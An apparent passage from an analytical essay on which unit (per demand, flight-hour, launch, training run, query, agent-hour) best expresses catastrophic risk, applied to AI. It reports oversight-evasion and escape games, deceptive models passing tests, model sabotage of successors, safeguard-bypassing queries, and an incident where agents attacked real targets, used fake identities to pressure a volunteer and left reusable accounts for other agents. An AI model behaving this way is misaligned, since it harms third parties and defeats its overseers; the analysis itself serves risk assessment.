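| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

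Converting one scale into the other requires a demand rate. A valve at the upper end of level 4 fails on 1 demand in 10,000. With one demand a year, it causes an accident once in 10,000 years. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives 1.1 in 100 million per hour, which is close to the upper end of level 4 on the other scale. The two scales therefore agree at about the point where the standard switches between them. With one demand every ten years, the valve's accident rate would be ten times lower.

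With a demand every day, the answer depends on why the valve fails. If it has an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of sticking each time, the risk compounds to about 3.6% a year, or roughly four in a million per hour. This moves the valve from the strictest level on the per-demand scale to the weakest on the per-hour scale.

Alternatively, the valve may break without anyone noticing and stay broken. If mechanics test it once a year, a breakdown goes undetected for half a year on average, so a 1-in-10,000 chance of finding the valve broken at a random moment implies 2 breakdowns per 10,000 years. If demands come every day, each breakdown causes an accident within a day and is then repaired, so the risk is 0.02% a year. Compounding the 1-in-10,000 figure over a year of daily demands would overstate the risk by a factor of about 180. Failures per hour is the better unit here, because more frequent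 demands expose a broken valve sooner but don't make it break more often.

AI safeguards can fail in both ways. If a filter receives 1,000 harmful requests a day and misses 1 in 10,000 at random, it would let through about 36 a year, although the same failure rate would put a rarely used shutdown valve in the strictest level. If the filter instead works perfectly until an update breaks it, the number of updates and the time before anyone notices matter more than the number of requests.

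The bottom of level 4 is also the lowest failure rate that IEC 61508 lets designers claim for a complex electronic system. A designer who believes a system fails only once in 10 billion hours can still claim no better than one failure in a billion hours.

### Rocket launches

Nearly all the danger that a rocket poses to people on the ground comes within minutes of lift-off, so US regulators limit the risk per launch. The expected number of public casualties (deaths or serious injuries) must not exceed 0.0001 per launch. This limit covers debris, toxic release and blast combined, and replaced separate limits for each. To calculate the expected number, analysts multiply the probability of each kind of failure at each point in the flight by the number of casualties it would be expected to cause, then add up the results. In addition, no member of the public may face more than a one-in-a-million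 chance of becoming a casualty in any one launch.

An expected number of casualties does not show how many people a single failure could hurt, so a separate rule requires operators to guard against failures that would hurt unusually many people.

None of these limits depends on the number of launches. The table assumes that every launch is exactly at both limits and that one person is always in the most exposed place.

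| Launches per year | Expected casualties per year | Annual risk to the most exposed person |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 in 100 |

Every launch in the table complies with the rules, but at 100 launches a year that person's risk reaches the level that Britain's nuclear regulator treats as the maximum for a neighbour of a nuclear site. The British figure counts only deaths. At 1,000 launches a year, the risk matches the highest risk of death that British regulators found large groups of workers ordinarily accepted.

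Commercial launches under US licences rose from fewer than 25 a year in the mid-2010s to well over 100 by 2024, so the total risk that the rules permit grew several times over with no change in the limit. Expected casualties add up across launches for the country as a whole, but the permitted risk to an individual grew less, because launches take place at several sites and few people live near more than one.

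The launch is still a good unit, because multiplying the risk per launch by the number of launches in a year gives the annual risk, as long as the result is small. But the rules set no limit on annual risk.

### When a unit fits

A unit fits a risk when doubling the number of units, with everything else unchanged, roughly doubles the expected number of catastrophes. Launches meet this condition. Flight-hours meet it for a fault that can occur at any time during a flight, but not for one that matters only at take-off.

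The FAA's list of standard probabilities uses different units for different events. It lists aborted take-offs per flight, at 1.5 in 10,000, because a flight involves one take-off however long it lasts. It lists the most severe gusts that a design must withstand per flight-hour, at 1 in 100,000, because more time in the air means more chances to meet one. It lists lavatory fires in both units.

The Space Shuttle shows how a precise figure can have the wrong unit. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68. The fleet spent about 1,320 days in space, which gives one loss per 16,000 hours. That hourly figure implies that a ten-day mission was twice as risky as a five-day one, but the failures that destroyed both shuttles began during launch, so the actual difference was probably small.

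Some risks depend on both the number of flights and their length, as in the invented example of 10 in 100 million per flight plus 1 in 100 million per hour. An analyst can then give both numbers, or give one number for a stated length of flight. Operators can lower a single hourly average without reducing any danger. For example, an airline that replaced its short routes with long ones would report a lower risk per hour, although its take-offs would be no safer.

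Several units that people use for AI fail the test. Deployments fail it when they might all share one flaw, as in the earlier two-class example, and years fail it unless the models in use stay about equally dangerous.

It would help to know how much of the danger from AI comes with each new model, like the risk of take-off, and how much builds up while models are running, like the risk of cruising. If most of it comes with each new model, a company that kept its models in service for twice as long would halve its monthly risk without making the next model any safer. If most of it builds up while models are running, the longer service would not change the company's monthly risk, and a figure per model would not show the extra months of exposure.

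## Risk per training run

A training run is a single act that may create something new, so its closest precedents are experiments that some physicists feared could destroy the world. Physicists examined two of these in detail, the first atomic bomb test and a particle collider. People still quote probabilities for both. However, no calculation supports the best-known figure, and the collider's reviewers drew wrong conclusions from the probabilities they used.

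### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 Edward Teller asked a small group of physicists at Berkeley what an atomic bomb would do to the air. If two nitrogen nuclei collide hard enough, they can fuse and release energy. If a bomb started this reaction, and the air produced heat faster than it lost it, the reaction would spread around the world. In an interview printed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015), Hans Bethe, who led the bomb project's theorists, recalled working out that the nuclei were extremely unlikely to fuse. Emil Konopinski later did a fuller calculation at Los Alamos and reached the same conclusion.

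Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds the Los Alamos argument convincing but points out that the report on it contains no probability of catastrophe and no result from which one could be calculated. The report does mention a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than assumed, and it recommends further work.

The famous number comes from an interview with Arthur Compton, who had been Robert Oppenheimer's superior, that the novelist Pearl Buck published in *American Weekly* in 1959. According to Kent, Compton said he had decided to stop the test if the chance of catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* also gives three in a million, but Horgan and The Guardian's *AI firms warned to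 calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) give one in three million, which is nine times lower. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gives three in 100,000, which is ten times higher than three in a million.

Buck probably did write three in a million, but Bethe thought she had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In 2000 Bethe told Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton must have made the number up and that it was far too large. Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, because Compton never corrected the article. If so, the number shows how much risk Compton was willing to take but isn't evidence of how much risk there was.

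The unit is also easy to misuse, because repeated events don't always carry independent risks. Governments have since set off about 2,000 nuclear explosions, and compounding three in a million over all of them gives 0.6%. That overstates the risk, because the laws of physics are the same for every explosion. If a bomb of that power could ignite the air, the first one would probably have done so, and repeating the test added almost no risk. Fresh doubt arose only when someone built a much more powerful bomb. This danger is therefore better measured per advance to a new level of power than per explosion.

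### What the collider limits covered

According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), the strangelet disaster feared at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, described earlier, could have happened only if strangelets existed, formed fairly stable lumps and carried a negative charge, and the collider could make them. Physicists had good theoretical arguments against several of these conditions, but such arguments can weaken. Advances in string theory, for example, later weakened one physicist's case for ruling out black holes at particle accelerators.

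One group of reviewers for Brookhaven, the laboratory that ran the collider, and another from CERN therefore looked for limits that relied less on theory. They used the fact that the Moon and the stars have survived cosmic rays. The table gives some of the resulting upper limits on the risk, with the expected deaths in a world of six billion people if the true risk equaled the limit.

| Upper limit | Ten-year run | Per year | Expected deaths over the run |
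|---|---|---|---|
| CERN group, main limit | 2 in 100 million | 2 in a billion | 120 |
| CERN group, slow destruction of the Earth | 2 in a million | 2 in 10 million | 12,000 |
| Brookhaven group, most favourable assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 2 in a trillion | 0.12 |
| Brookhaven group, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million | 60,000 |

Both groups stated their limits for the ten years that Brookhaven planned to run the collider. It ran for more than twenty, so the published limits covered less than half of its working life.

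The CERN group claimed that, under its main limit, the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years. That period would contain 50 million ten-year runs. At a risk of 2 in 100 million per run, the expected number of catastrophes would be one, and the chance of at least one would be 63%. The group's mistake was the same as thinking that a 100-year flood cannot come for 100 years. Kent told the group about the error in January 2000.

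The limits are also weaker than they look. Kent shows that a risk at the Brookhaven group's limit would have left the Moon a 37% chance of surviving to the present, so its survival is only weak evidence against such a risk. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, limits with 95% confidence would be about three times higher. However, these are upper limits, not estimates, and the true risk was zero if current theory is right.

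Kent's main complaint is that the reviewers judged their own limits acceptable without comparing them with any existing standard. The first version of the Brookhaven review described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The reviewers removed the remark after Kent objected.

For comparison, he uses British rules on radioactive waste, which allow a risk of about one in a million per year for accidents that might kill five people. A disaster that killed six billion would have to be roughly a billion times rarer, or less likely than one in 10^15 per year. The CERN group's main limit is two million times higher than that. Counting the lives of future generations would tighten the standard to one in 10^22 per year.

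Some physicists proposed a more lenient comparison, the "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial risk if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, about one in a billion per year. The CERN group's limit narrowly fails this test because, stated per year, it is twice the asteroid risk. A reader who forgot to convert the ten-year figure would think it was twenty times the asteroid risk. Kent rejects the test because an unavoidable natural danger does not justify adding an avoidable one.

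Kent's own standard is hard to apply because no safety argument is reliable enough to establish a risk of one in 10^15. In an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, he called even a one-in-a-million chance of error alarmingly high when the Earth is at stake. His procedural advice is more useful. He wanted society to agree on acceptable limits before an experiment, experts with no stake in the experiment to help review it, and cautious preliminary experiments to test the theory first.

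### The Compton constant

Engels and colleagues define the "Compton constant" as the probability that powerful AI will escape human control. Max Tegmark, a co-author, wants every company trying to build superintelligence to calculate it. According to The Guardian, he has calculated a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. That is a slightly different event, because an AI could pose a threat without escaping human control.

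The Compton constant covers much more than one training run. Engels and colleagues imagine developers using a trusted weak AI to oversee a stronger one. If that works, they trust the stronger AI to oversee a still stronger one, and so on up to superintelligence. Control fails if any step fails. If each of ten steps succeeds 98% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 82% of the time, so the constant is 18%. Each step involves a new model and therefore at least one training run, so treating 18% as the risk per run would overstate it about ninefold.

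The 18% figure would cover only one company. Tegmark refers to the probability that "we will lose control", and humanity would lose control if any company did. If three companies each had an independent 18% risk, the probability that at least one would lose control would be about 45%.

Engels and colleagues had language models play four games in which one side tries to outwit an overseer. The overseer's task is to identify a secret killer among villagers, decide which side of a debate is right, find a flaw planted in computer code, or stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story. From the results, they estimated how often the best chain of oversight would succeed against a model rated 400 points above the first overseer. On the chess rating scale they use, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a game.

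The estimated success rates were 13.5% for the hunt for the killer, 10.0% for the planted flaw, 9.4% for the escape story and 51.7% for the debate, where a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The failure rates in the first three games are close to Tegmark's 90%. This is only weak support for his figure, because the models were instructed to cheat or escape, the calculation treats the steps as independent, and nobody knows how many points will separate a real superintelligence from its overseers.

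Companies may also repeat the climb. If each attempt has a probability p of permanent loss of control, and attempts come at intervals of τ, Engels and colleagues give the chance of still being in control after time t as:

P(control) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

If p, the chance of losing control in each attempt, is 10% and there is one attempt a year, the chance of still being in control falls to one half after 6.6 years. With an attempt every six months, it falls to one half after 3.3 years. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, so it would be wrong if they all shared a flaw. But it shows that the Compton constant is a risk per attempt, and converting it to a risk per year requires knowing how often attempts occur.

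### State and step hazard

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks, which come from being in a certain state, from step risks, which come from moving to a new one. An asteroid impact is a state risk because the risk grows with every year the Earth goes undefended. The first atomic bomb test posed a step risk. Gan applies the distinction to AI and notes that Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2026) also separate risk that accrues with time from risk that accrues with progress.

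State hazard is the danger of operating models of a given capability. A model in use can act against its developers' intentions, and it has more chances to do so the longer they use it. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a more capable model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability advances, however long the advance takes. Gan combines the two in one hazard rate:

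λ = [h(F) + k(F) × v] × exp(−S)

F is capability, on a scale from 0 (an AI that automates coding) to 1 (an AI that outperforms top human experts). The state hazard h(F) is the hazard per month of operating a model with capability F. The step hazard k(F) is the hazard per unit of capability gained, so multiplying it by v, the capability gained per month, also gives a hazard per month. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.693 to it halves both hazards.

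Leaving safety knowledge out for the moment, the cumulative hazard of the whole climb from 0 to 1 is:

H = ∫ h(F)/v dF + ∫ k(F) dF

The speed v appears only in the first term. A company that advances at half the speed spends twice as long at each capability level, which doubles its total state hazard but doesn't change its total step hazard.

The AI Futures Project's 75% chance of takeover at full speed corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. This illustration assumes that half of that hazard is state hazard and half is step hazard.

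| How the company makes the climb | State | Step | Total | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.386 | 75% |
| Twice the time, nothing extra learned | 1.386 | 0.693 | 2.079 | 87.5% |
| Twice the time, safety work halves both hazards | 0.693 | 0.347 | 1.040 | 65% |
| Half the time, no safety knowledge lost | 0.347 | 0.693 | 1.040 | 65% |
| Instantly, no safety knowledge lost | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 50% |

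Slowing down is therefore dangerous if nobody uses the time well. To break even after doubling the time, the company must reduce both hazards by a third. A company that rushes has less time for safety research and would probably face higher hazards at every level, so the last two rows do not show that rushing is safer. The better pace depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which, as Gan emphasises, nobody has measured.

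The even split between state and step hazard is also an assumption. Doubling the time without learning anything would raise the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 93% if state hazard made up nine-tenths of the total, but only to 78% if it made up one-tenth.

A pause removes step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues because people keep using the existing models. The risk during a pause therefore depends on which models are in use. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start of the climb adds only 0.018 to the cumulative hazard, because the first model is fairly safe and becomes safer as research continues. Just before the last milestone, the state hazard is about 0.6 a month, so a one-month pause then would carry a risk of more than 40%.

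Earlier arguments for delay mostly treated AI as a step risk and counted only other dangers as state risks. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates that delaying superintelligence by a year would lower the risk from AI by about 1% and raise the risk from natural disasters by only 0.0001%. Nuclear war, with an assumed 1 in 1,000 chance per century of causing an existential catastrophe, adds about 0.001% a year. Delay is clearly worthwhile on those figures. But waiting adds far more risk if existing AI models are dangerous. The 0.018 in Gan's scenario is about 1,800 times the yearly figure for nuclear war. The pause is still worthwhile in that scenario because Gan assumes that a year of safety research removes almost two-thirds of all later hazard.

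### Why the size of a run matters

Only the step hazard is naturally measured per training run, and its value per run depends on the number of runs. In the illustration, the whole climb carries a step hazard of 0.693, or a 50% chance of catastrophe. A company could make the climb in one large run or many smaller ones. The table divides the step hazard equally among the runs.

| Runs in the climb | Step hazard per run | Chance of catastrophe per run | Chance over the whole climb |
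|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.173 | 16% | 50% |
| 20 | 0.035 | 3.4% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.7% | 50% |

Splitting the climb into four runs quarters the hazard per run without making anyone safer. If a regulator limited the risk to 1% per run, a company could comply by making the climb in 69 runs. It could do this with little or no deception, because developers already build models in stages. They train a model on a vast body of text, then train it further on particular skills, and often release several improved versions. One company might count all this as a single run and another as five. Companies also do many small experimental runs, and counting those would further lower the average risk per run.

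The total stays the same because Gan's equation assumes that step hazards add up. A reasonable objection is that one large jump may be more dangerous than several small ones of the same total size, because with small jumps developers can examine each new model before building the next. If the hazard of a jump grew with the square of its size, for example, four quarter-size jumps would together carry a quarter of the hazard of the single large one.

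In the model of Engels and colleagues, splitting oversight into more steps can reduce the total risk as well as the risk per step. Suppose the final AI is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, each point of general ability adds a point of skill at the oversight game, and an overseer has an 800-point advantage over an equally able opponent. If the first overseer oversees the final AI directly, the two are evenly matched and oversight fails half the time. With four steps of 200 points, the overseer is 600 points ahead in each step and fails 3% of the time, so the whole chain fails 12% of the time.

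Too many steps raise the failure rate again, because each step is another chance to fail. With eight steps, the rate in this example rises to 13%. If an overseer has no advantage over an equally capable AI, splitting the gap into even two steps raises the failure rate. In that case, for an AI 100 points above the first overseer, one step fails 64% of the time and a chain of four fails 95% of the time. In three of the games that Engels and colleagues tested, the best number of steps grew as the final AI became more capable. In the search for planted flaws, two steps were best against opponents in a middle range of capability, and one step was best against the most capable opponents.

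Smaller steps are probably safer if developers learn from each new model and can stop when they find something wrong. They provide no protection if a company uses the same tests each time and continues regardless of the results, or if a deceptive model passes every test. In those cases, the risk per run falls only because the same total risk is divided among more runs.

### Capability or compute as the unit

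Measuring step hazard per unit of capability avoids the problem of run-splitting, because four small advances add up to the same gain as one large one. But the hazard per unit is unlikely to be constant. In Gan's scenario, it rises ninefold from the start of the climb in capability to the end. If a company divided that climb into four runs with equal gains in capability, the step risks would be about 6%, 10%, 17% and 28%. An average of about 16% would be misleading for every run except the third.

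Capability also has no natural scale. Test scores, the length of task a model can complete and the speed at which it does research can rank models differently, and a 10% gain on one measure may be a 50% gain on another. An analyst could adjust the scale so that every unit carried the same hazard, but this would require knowing the hazards in advance. It is more practical to state where an advance starts and ends, as in "a 6% risk in going from a model that automates coding to one that also designs its own experiments". Assessors may still disagree about whether a model has reached the second level, but the company cannot lower the figure by counting runs differently.

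Compute, the amount of computer processing a company uses, is much easier to measure. Regulators can detect large concentrations of chips, and splitting one large run into four doesn't reduce the total compute if the work is the same. But compute is an input, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount. In Gan's scenario, an AI at the end of the rise in capability does research ten times as fast as one at the start, using the same compute.

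A fixed estimate of risk per unit of compute would be too high early on and too low later. The last three months of Gan's 18-month scenario use about a third of the compute but account for three quarters of the cumulative hazard, so the hazard per unit of compute is about six times the average for the earlier months. A compute limit could still be a good rule because officials can enforce it, but they would have to lower it as methods improved to keep the risk the same.

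Compute might also help to separate the two hazards. The compute a company uses to train models roughly measures how fast it is advancing, and the compute it uses to run them roughly measures how much its existing models are doing. Adding the two amounts would hide the difference between a company that trains a new model every month and one that serves more customers with an old model.

### When the danger begins

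A per-run figure must also specify when the exposure starts and stops. Some of the danger comes during training, before the developer has a finished model to test. In a three-month run, for example, the new model may become more capable than its predecessor after one month. In later stages of training, developers often let a model practise tasks with software tools, so it can act before anyone has finished assessing it. A developer who tests only the finished model leaves out this risk, even though it comes from the run itself and stops if the developer ends the run early.

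The end of the exposure is no easier to define. If a model in internal use sabotages the training of its successor, the harm may appear only in the next run, and an assessor would have to decide which run to attribute it to. If the developer publishes the weights, state hazard can continue long after it stops offering the model.

The reported risk per run can depend heavily on when the developer stops counting. Suppose, for illustration, that the hazard is 0.5% during training, 0.1% a month during four months of internal use and 0.3% a month during twelve months of public use. The developer could report a risk per run of 0.5% if it stopped counting at the end of training, 0.9% if it stopped at release, or 4.4% if it stopped at the model's retirement. The highest figure is almost nine times the lowest.

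A faster release schedule can lower the risk per run while raising the annual risk, so a regulator who looks only at the risk per run could mistake an increase in annual risk for an improvement in safety. If the company replaces its public model every six months instead of every twelve, the risk per run falls from 4.4% to 2.7% because each model is in public use for half as long. But the company now trains two models a year and uses both internally before release, so its annual risk rises from 4.4% to 5.3%.

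Estimates are clearer when they give the step hazard for a described advance and the state hazard as a separate rate for each stage of use. For example, a reader can work out the total risk for any release schedule from "0.5% for the advance, then 0.1% a month internally and 0.3% a month after release." The monthly rates will need revising when the model gets new tools or many more users, because a month of use by a hundred engineers exposes the world to much less risk than a month of use by a hundred million customers.

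## Risk per query, per agent-hour and per deployed model

A model that answers a billion questions in a month poses a different danger from one whose weights are stored unused on a server, and no single unit measures both. The table matches four dangers with the units that fit them best. An agent here means an AI system that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps.

| Danger | Unit | What adds exposure |
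|---|---|---|
| A user gets dangerous help | Query sent in an attempt at misuse | More attackers, or more tries by each |
| An agent does harm on its own initiative | Agent-hour (one agent working for one hour) | More agents, or longer work |
| A thief copies the weights | Model-month (one model's weights in storage for one month) | Longer storage |
| Someone misuses weights that the developer has published | No unit with an end date | Every month after release |

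Risk per query is a poor unit for misuse because most people ask harmless questions. If a company doubled its traffic by attracting students who want homework help, its average risk per query would halve, but no one would be safer.

### Forecasting rare answers from a small test

Safety tests use hundreds or thousands of queries, while the public sends billions a day. A dangerous answer that occurs once in a million queries would probably not appear in testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposes a way to predict such answers before release.

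A model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query may get a refusal one time and dangerous instructions the next. "Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" defines a query's "elicitation probability" as the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If a hundred queries all draw refusals in an ordinary test, they look equally safe, but one may have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 and another of one in a billion.

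The highest elicitation probability in a set tends to rise as the set grows, because a larger set is more likely to include an unusually effective query. To predict how fast it rises, Jones and colleagues turn each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which goes up with p. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests that among the highest scores the share S of queries above a given score roughly follows a straight line:

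ln S = aψ + b

The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extends the line. Setting S to 1/n then gives the score to expect from the worst of n queries.

As an invented example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million (10^-6), and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000 (10^-4). The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The straight line implies that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries.

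| Number of queries | Expected elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |

If a developer's worst test query worked once in 10,000 tries, the developer should expect a million queries to include one that works about once in 15 tries.

The same line gives the share of queries above any chosen danger level, and the chance that at least one of n queries, each asked once, produces the behaviour:

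P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This is the compounding formula with a separate probability for each query. The total probability can be high even if no single query is likely to work.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They measured how likely several Claude models were to reply with one specific sentence of correct information, or with its key word. They then used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict results for much larger sets. The table compares their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The errors are averages on a logarithmic scale, converted into multiples.

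| Forecast | Error of the new method | Error of the bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of queries above a danger level | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one dangerous answer | 20-fold | 300-fold |

Forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. Since the average error was 50-fold, the forecasts outside that range must have missed by more than a thousandfold on average. Most of those misses must have involved tiny probabilities, because the average absolute error was below two percentage points. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates matter because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

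Calculating the probability of one fixed sentence takes little compute, but it leaves out every other wording of the same information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each query and checked them for a key word. Their forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, and correctly predicted whether that query would work more than half the time in three out of four cases. They also tested whether a developer's standing instructions to a model could lead it to choose power-seeking options in multiple-choice questions. Those forecasts were off by about five percentage points on average, though a model that picks such an option in a multiple-choice question might not act on it.

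Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, address the reliance on fixed sentences. They alter a model to give harmful answers more often, sample from it, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling from the original model directly.

They also found that rewording a query without changing its meaning can greatly alter the chance of a harmful answer. For one query about demeaning people because of their gender, rewording raised that chance from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 for Phi-4, a small Microsoft model. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk when many people ask the same thing in their own words.

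Even specialists sometimes multiply the risk per query by the number of queries and treat the result as a probability. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues consider a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, and give the daily probability of at least one harmful answer as 1, when it is about 63%.

### Which queries, and whose

A risk per query is specific to a population of queries. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) randomly generate artificial prompts and estimate how often these prompts cause extremely long or repetitive answers. Their estimates changed substantially with the method of generating prompts, and they warn against reading the estimates as rates of such answers in public use.

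Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tested unreleased models in conditions closer to public use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, they had a model write the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations and counted how often it misbehaved. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the behaviour occurred 35.2 times per 100,000 after release, about 21 times as often. Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming that each rate would match the previous model's, but they were better for most of the rates that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more.

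Replaying conversations works for common misbehaviour but not for very rare events. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour at about 3 in 100,000. At a billion replies a day, misbehaviour just rarer than that could occur almost 30,000 times a day. They also left out business customers and programmers who connect their own software to the models, and these groups may account for some of the riskiest uses.

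Attackers who adapt are a bigger problem for any per-query figure. Jones and colleagues assume that attackers draw their queries from the same population as the test and don't learn from the results. Suppose one query in 100,000 reliably gets past a model's safeguards, and 1,000 attackers send 100 random queries each. On average, they will find one that works. If the attacker who finds it posts it online, all 1,000 can use it the next day, raising the number of dangerous answers a thousandfold with no increase in traffic.

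A dangerous answer also leads to a catastrophe only if several other things happen. Many of the target sentences in the experiments name only one ingredient or technique. Suppose that a model gives 1,000 dangerous answers a year, that one in 100 reaches somebody with the intent and skill to use it, and that one in 1,000 of those people carries out a catastrophic attack. The expected number of catastrophes is then 0.01 a year. Testing the model's answers can improve the estimate of the first number, but the other two depend on people and on how hard the attack is.

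### From attack attempts to annual harm

Some analysts now try to estimate the whole chain, especially for cyberattacks. Their models resemble the event trees of nuclear engineers:

annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Analysts split an attack's chance of success into the chances of its steps, such as getting into a network and then moving from one machine to another. Experts estimate each number for attackers without AI, then again for attackers who have a model of a given ability. The analysts usually give each input a range and sample many combinations, which gives a distribution of possible annual damage.

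The figures below are invented, but they show how such a model behaves.

| Input | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 20 | 25 |
| Attempts per group each year | 50 | 80 |
| Chance of success at each of four steps | 50%, 40%, 50%, 30% | 60%, 50%, 60%, 40% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 3% | 7.2% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected annual damage | $6 million | $28.8 million |

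No single input rises by more than 60%, but together they raise expected damage almost fivefold. The increase, or marginal risk, is $22.8 million a year. Errors in the inputs multiply in the same way, so if experts set all seven AI-assisted inputs 20% too high, the result would be about 3.6 times the correct value.

The expected damage doesn't give the probability of a catastrophe. This example has 144 successful attacks a year, and a large economy could afford all of them. To estimate the chance of an attack that cripples a power grid, analysts would need to know how damage varies between attacks, but they have the least data on the rare, very costly ones.

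A more basic objection is that experts could estimate annual damage directly. An expert who has examined a new model may already consider how criminals and defenders will respond, but the multiplication leaves this out unless someone adds it. If high profits doubled the number of attempts again, the damage in the example would reach $57.6 million. If defenders responded and cut the success rate of each step by a quarter, it would fall to $9.1 million. Nuclear engineers have less of this problem because pumps don't respond to incentives as criminals do.

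Defenders of the detailed approach reply that narrow questions are easier to answer and ensure that all the experts have the same attack in mind. A detailed model also shows which step protects the victims most, which a single estimate of annual damage can't do. But experts may agree on every narrow question and still reject the total because they think the model omits something important. The direct estimate seems the safer choice for the total until someone has checked the detailed models against real attacks. Collecting both estimates would be useful, since a large gap would suggest that the model or the experts have missed something.

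### Aviation's number applied to agents

An agent that works unattended can do harm without anyone asking for it, and it has more opportunities the longer it runs. This makes the agent-hour look like a natural counterpart to the flight-hour, for which aviation's limit is one in a billion. Suppose that a company runs 30,000 agents around the clock and that each just meets that limit:

30,000 × 8,760 hours = 263 million agent-hours a year

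H = 263 million × 1 in a billion = 0.263

P = 1 − exp(−0.263) = 23%

If failures are independent, the company has a 23% chance each year of causing at least one catastrophe. The hourly limit works much better in aviation because exposure grows more slowly there and an accident destroys one airplane. In less than two years, these agents would accumulate the 500 million hours that a best-selling type of airplane might fly over its entire time in service. To keep the annual risk to 1%, the company would need a limit of about one in 26 billion per agent-hour.

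The calculation also understates the risk, because it counts only one way of failing. If the agents could fail in 100 ways, each at the limit, the company should expect 26 catastrophes a year.

Agents that share the same weights probably do not fail independently. If all 30,000 always failed in the same hour, the annual risk would be about one in 114,000 instead of 23%. But 30,000 agents failing at once could be far worse than one agent failing.

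By the rule of three, confirming the one-in-a-billion rate would take 3 billion agent-hours without a catastrophe. That is more than 11 years of this company's operations, and the company would replace its models many times before then.

An agent-hour is also a less stable unit than a flight-hour. If new chips let agents work twice as fast, a company could do the same work in half the agent-hours, and its calculated exposure would halve even though the agents took the same number of actions. The risk per hour also depends on what the agent can access, so hours in a sealed test environment need a separate rate from hours with the passwords to a company's servers.

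### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, discovered that agents in one of its hacking exercises had targeted real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a volunteer to approve it. The volunteer refused. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (8%).

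This figure averages over very different models, which is one reason it is not a general rate at which agents misbehave.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

With a different mix of models, the same exercise could have produced a rate anywhere from zero to 21%.

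The test conditions were also unusual. AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't finish the task without breaking the rules, but agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional test.

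The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single sustained effort by one agent, so 19 overstates the number of separate events.

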